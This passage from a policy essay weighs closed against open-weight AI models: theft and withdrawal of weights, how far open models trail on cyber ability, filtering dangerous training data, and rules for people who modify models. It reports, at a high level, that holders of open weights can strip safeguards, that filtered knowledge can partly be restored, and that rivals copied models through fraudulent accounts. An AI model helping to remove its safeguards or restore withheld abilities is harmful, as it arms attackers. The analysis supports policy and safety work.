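| Who has the weights | The developer and its cloud provider | Also the thief, and anyone the thief passes them to | Anyone |
| Can the developer monitor use? | Yes | Only on its own servers | Only on its own servers |
| Can the developer improve the safeguards? | Yes, for all users | Only in its own copy | Only in its own copy and later versions |
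| Can anyone withdraw the model? | Yes | Only by recovering every copy | No |
| Main remaining control points | Customer checks and monitoring | Police work, and companies that rent out chips | Companies that host the model, and defences outside it |

The US government was able to take two of Anthropic's models offline for 19 days in June 2026 because Anthropic controlled access to them. An order could not have taken down a model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

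A state that stole a model would probably keep it secret, since publishing it would also arm that state's rivals. A criminal might sell it, and a single leak would then make it public. The best time to act is before the theft, which is a good reason for inspectors to check developers' security.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer monitor users, ban them or take the model back, and anyone who holds the weights can remove the safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* therefore describes the release of a dangerous open-weight model as a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

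Competitors can also copy part of a hosted model's ability without obtaining its weights, by training another model on its answers. The House report cites federal investigations that found major Chinese developers had done this to American models, using fraudulent accounts and networks of intermediaries. Checking a hosted model's customers can therefore slow the spread of its abilities as well as its misuse.

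### How far open models trail

A limit on access to the leading closed models works only until someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model. In July 2026 AISI compared two Chinese open-weight models with earlier closed ones, using short cyber tasks and simulated attacks on whole networks. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, examined one of the same models, from the company Z.ai, in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into indexes. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses its general index, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) uses its cyber index to estimate how far Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, lags behind closed ones.

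| Source | What it compared | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | General ability | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| Edwards and Emberson | General ability | Average of the best since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Lee and Barry | Cyber ability | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI had measured 6 to 10 months on cyber tasks for most of 2025, so by its tests open models have since caught up somewhat. On Epoch AI's general index, the average lag has grown slightly from the three months reported in *Open-weight models lag state-of-the-art by around 3 months on average* (Emberson, 2025). *How far behind are open models?* reports a longer lag on private benchmarks (8 to 10 months) than on public ones (4 to 6 months), possibly because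 developers can tune their models to questions they have seen.

The House report argues that nobody can still assume Chinese models are safely six months behind in cybersecurity. It relies on a finding by Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits by itself, as Claude Mythos Preview could five months earlier. Lee and Barry's estimate of six or seven months is less dramatic, because the best closed models at that point had not yet reached the level of Mythos Preview. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 simulated attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was Irregular's best result for an open model, but it was behind those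 of the leading models. The committees are right that six months is not a safe margin, but the evidence points to a lag of about that length, not a much shorter one.

These measurements cover general and cyber ability. AISI warns against extending its results to other fields, so the lag for dangerous biology could differ.

### How long a control holds, and what the time is worth

The price of a given ability also falls quickly. On short cyber tasks that both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2, released four months later, cost $6.12. That is a factor of about 2.5, or roughly fifteenfold over a year if the trend continued. In a second such pair, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. That is a factor of about 45, but V4-Pro did much worse on long attacks. Prices may also have fallen more than real costs, because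 the House report says that leading Chinese developers are running heavy losses with state support.

Hardware requirements fall too. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models that fit on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. That finding dates from August 2025, and the largest open models have grown since.

Together, these figures suggest how long a control lasts. If a closed model gains a dangerous ability in April and its developer restricts access, people who can rent a cluster of chips, or use a host that runs open models, can expect an equivalent open model between August and November. Someone who wants to run it at home, where no host can see what they do, may have to wait until about the following April. The control fails sooner if someone steals the weights, and lasts longer if open developers hold theirs back. *A Chinese lab's new model is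 nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026) reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for safety testing, but planned to do so for only two weeks.

A six-month delay helps most if defenders use the time. Suppose, with invented figures, that an ability adds 0.4 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe once anyone can use it. Withholding it for six months avoids a one-time 0.2 points. If defenders use those months to build something that permanently cuts the added risk by a quarter, they avoid another 0.1 points every year after release. Two years after release, their work has avoided as much risk as the delay did.

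Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations, is the best test so far of giving defenders a head start. Fasano and colleagues report that the participants found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model, but maintainers have repaired them much more slowly. A published fix can also reveal the flaw it closes. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could exploit Firefox flaws after the fixes were public but before users had received them. A head start therefore has to last from discovery until users have installed the repair.

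In biology, useful preparation takes longer than six months. A government can't build up vaccine production or get every DNA supplier to screen its orders in that time. Each delay still helps a little, and if developers restrict every new generation of models in the same way, the abilities available to everyone stay about half a year behind the frontier.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

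A developer that wants to publish a model's weights can try to keep the model from learning the most dangerous facts by filtering its training data. This resembles the EU's concentration limit for hydrogen peroxide. The resulting gap in knowledge is present in every copy of the weights.

The strongest evidence comes from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data with text about biological threats removed. The filtered models did much worse on tests of that subject and no worse on unrelated tests. They also resisted further training meant to restore the missing knowledge, using up to 300 million tokens of text, and outperformed models with safeguards added after training by more than a factor of ten.

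In August 2025, Anthropic reported a smaller effect from filtering information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of a model's training data. The model's advantage over random guessing on a test of harmful knowledge fell by a third, with no noticeable loss of general ability. The reduction may have been modest because a model can infer some of the missing facts from related science.

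Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed individual words and phrases from the training data, which harmed the model's knowledge of related subjects less than removing whole documents. Their largest filtered model was about as good at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging, but even their largest models were far smaller than frontier models.

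*Deep Ignorance* also demonstrates a serious gap in filtering. A filtered model can still use the missing information if a user or a search tool supplies it. A capable model that can read scientific papers may therefore still advise someone who finds the right ones. Among specialised design tools, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) tested Evo 2, an open model trained on genetic sequences. Its developers had left viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of its training data, but the researchers were able to restore part of the excluded ability.

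Filtering is most promising in biology and chemistry. Few people need the details of making a pathogen more dangerous, so a developer can leave out that material without making the model much less useful. Filtering can do little about the cyber abilities in which open models have recently advanced, because the skills for attacking software are mostly the skills for writing and repairing it. A model without them would be a poor programmer.

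### Duties for people who modify models

Thousands of downstream developers adapt models to jobs that the original developer has neither the time nor the knowledge to handle, such as answering medical questions. By early 2025 the platform Hugging Face hosted over 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others, according to Williams and colleagues. A downstream developer can increase a model's abilities or weaken its safeguards, sometimes by accident. Williams and colleagues compare three ways to deal with such changes.

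The government can regulate downstream developers directly, for example by requiring them to register, test their modified models and report incidents. A regulator could then act against the dangerous modification itself. But these rules would apply to many small companies and individuals, some of whom know too little about the original model to judge its risks.

The law can make the original developer responsible for foreseeable modifications. Before granting access, the developer could vet customers, limit how far they may retrain the model and leave a safety margin for likely changes. This keeps the number of regulated companies small, but it may encourage them to forbid useful changes or monitor customers excessively. A company could also set up a subsidiary to do retraining that the law forbids the parent from doing. Most of these measures are impractical once the weights are public,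 so the developer of an open model must meet this duty almost entirely when deciding whether to publish.

The lightest option is to rely on voluntary guidance and ordinary liability law. Courts can deal with harms that legislators did not foresee, and developers pay only for harm that happens. However, victims would struggle to prove which modification caused the harm. Few downstream developers could compensate the victims of a mass attack, so liability gives them little reason to prevent damage that far exceeds their assets.

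Williams and colleagues recommend guidance now, duties on original developers whenever a government regulates them, and direct duties on a few downstream developers if those measures prove insufficient. They sketch a rule that would cover a downstream developer only if the original model was already regulated and the developer either knowingly altered the safeguards in a significant way or had other reasons to believe that the change created an unacceptable risk. The developer would then have to register and show that the modified model was still safe enough. Similarly, a company that alters a certified aircraft needs a supplementary certificate for the effect on the whole plane.

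The rule sketched here is better targeted than one that covers everyone who retrains a model. It would not compel a criminal to register, but it would give the authorities grounds to act before an attack if they found someone secretly altering a dangerous model.

The EU uses a simpler test based on training compute. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general purpose model normally counts as the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. The company then has to document its changes. If the original model posed systemic risk, the company also takes on the stricter duties for such models.

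The invented model with 400 billion parameters from the earlier table took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so the limit of one third is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. By the usual formula, a company would have to retrain the model on 1.2 × 10^25 / (6 × 4 × 10^11) = 5 trillion tokens to reach it. A company that adapts the model with 3 billion tokens uses 7.2 × 10^21 FLOP, which is 0.02% of the original compute and about 1/1,700 of the limit.

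The EU's AI Office expects the limit to cover very few downstream developers. But compute is an even worse measure of danger for modifications than for original models. Williams and colleagues cite research on techniques for improving finished models, most of which raised test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Retraining for this purpose typically used less than 1% of the compute of the original training. The model in the example could then score like one trained with 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, even though the company that improved it used less than a thirtieth of the compute that would trigger the rule. A test based on how the modification changes the model's abilities or safeguards would catch such a case.

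### The case for openness

Open weights have benefits that a hosted service can't fully match. A hospital or bank can run the model on its own machines without sending data to the developer. Researchers can examine how the model works internally, and some of AISI's safety research depends on access to weights. Open weights also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, replies that a criminal group can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot.

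Some supporters of open models have become less certain. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert reconsiders the question after a series of critical software flaws came to light in October. Lambert sees the extra people and money now going into repairs as a sign that the system is working, but expects the rise in newly discovered flaws to take a long time to level off.

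Competition is a strong argument for openness. Companies that can download a capable model don't have to accept the prices of a few American firms. DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families, and Airbnb uses a customised Chinese model in about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Open weights also protect users against sudden decisions by a government or a developer. When Anthropic had to take its two models offline in June, its customers lost access, but a company running its own copy of an open model would not have been affected.

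In the November House report, two Republican committee chairs describe the same trend as a threat. They compare it with the spread of cheap Huawei network equipment, which Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove. They warn that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss, and that China's government wants lasting dependence on its technology. According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), they also warn that removing the models later would take years and cost taxpayers billions. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months.

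The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. Running the models on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China, as the committees acknowledge, and nobody can switch off a copy that a company already has. China can still withhold the next version, and the report notes that some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. The committees' concern about attackers is better founded. They describe breaches at several large South Korean financial institutions in September and October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

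The report's main proposal is to develop competitive American open-weight models. That would reduce dependence on China, but an attacker can misuse an American open model as easily as a Chinese one. A government that supports open models still needs a test for which ones are too dangerous to publish. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risk covers certain closed models but reportedly does not yet cover open ones, which nobody can withdraw once they are published.

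### Encryption as a precedent

Some supporters of open models have long argued that encryption software is a closer precedent for AI than chemicals are. Until the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition and required a licence to export it. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann released an encryption program called PGP, which soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years before dropping the case. Meanwhile, PGP's supporters printed its code as a book, which they could legally export and scan back into a computer.

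American companies bore much of the cost of the export controls on encryption, because they had to sell weakened versions abroad while foreign competitors sold strong ones. The government relaxed most of the rules by 2000, but in 2015 researchers discovered that many websites still accepted the weakened encryption. Controls meant to protect national security had left a flaw that let attackers break supposedly secure connections.

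This history is a good guide to how government controls would work on weights that are already public. Lawful companies would obey, copies would keep circulating abroad, and the government would gain little. The comparison is poor for unpublished models, because a single programmer could write strong encryption from published mathematics, whereas training a frontier model takes thousands of chips and a great deal of money. Governments therefore have a control point before publication that they never had with encryption.

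The release of PGP also settled the question of public access to strong encryption for decades, because good encryption stays secure for a long time. AI models fall behind within months, so developers and governments can decide again with each new generation whether to publish. A model can also help an attacker carry out a plot, by writing the exploit or correcting a mistake in the laboratory, whereas encryption can only hide it. The chemical precedent still applies to any materials the attacker has to buy, whether the model is hosted or downloaded.
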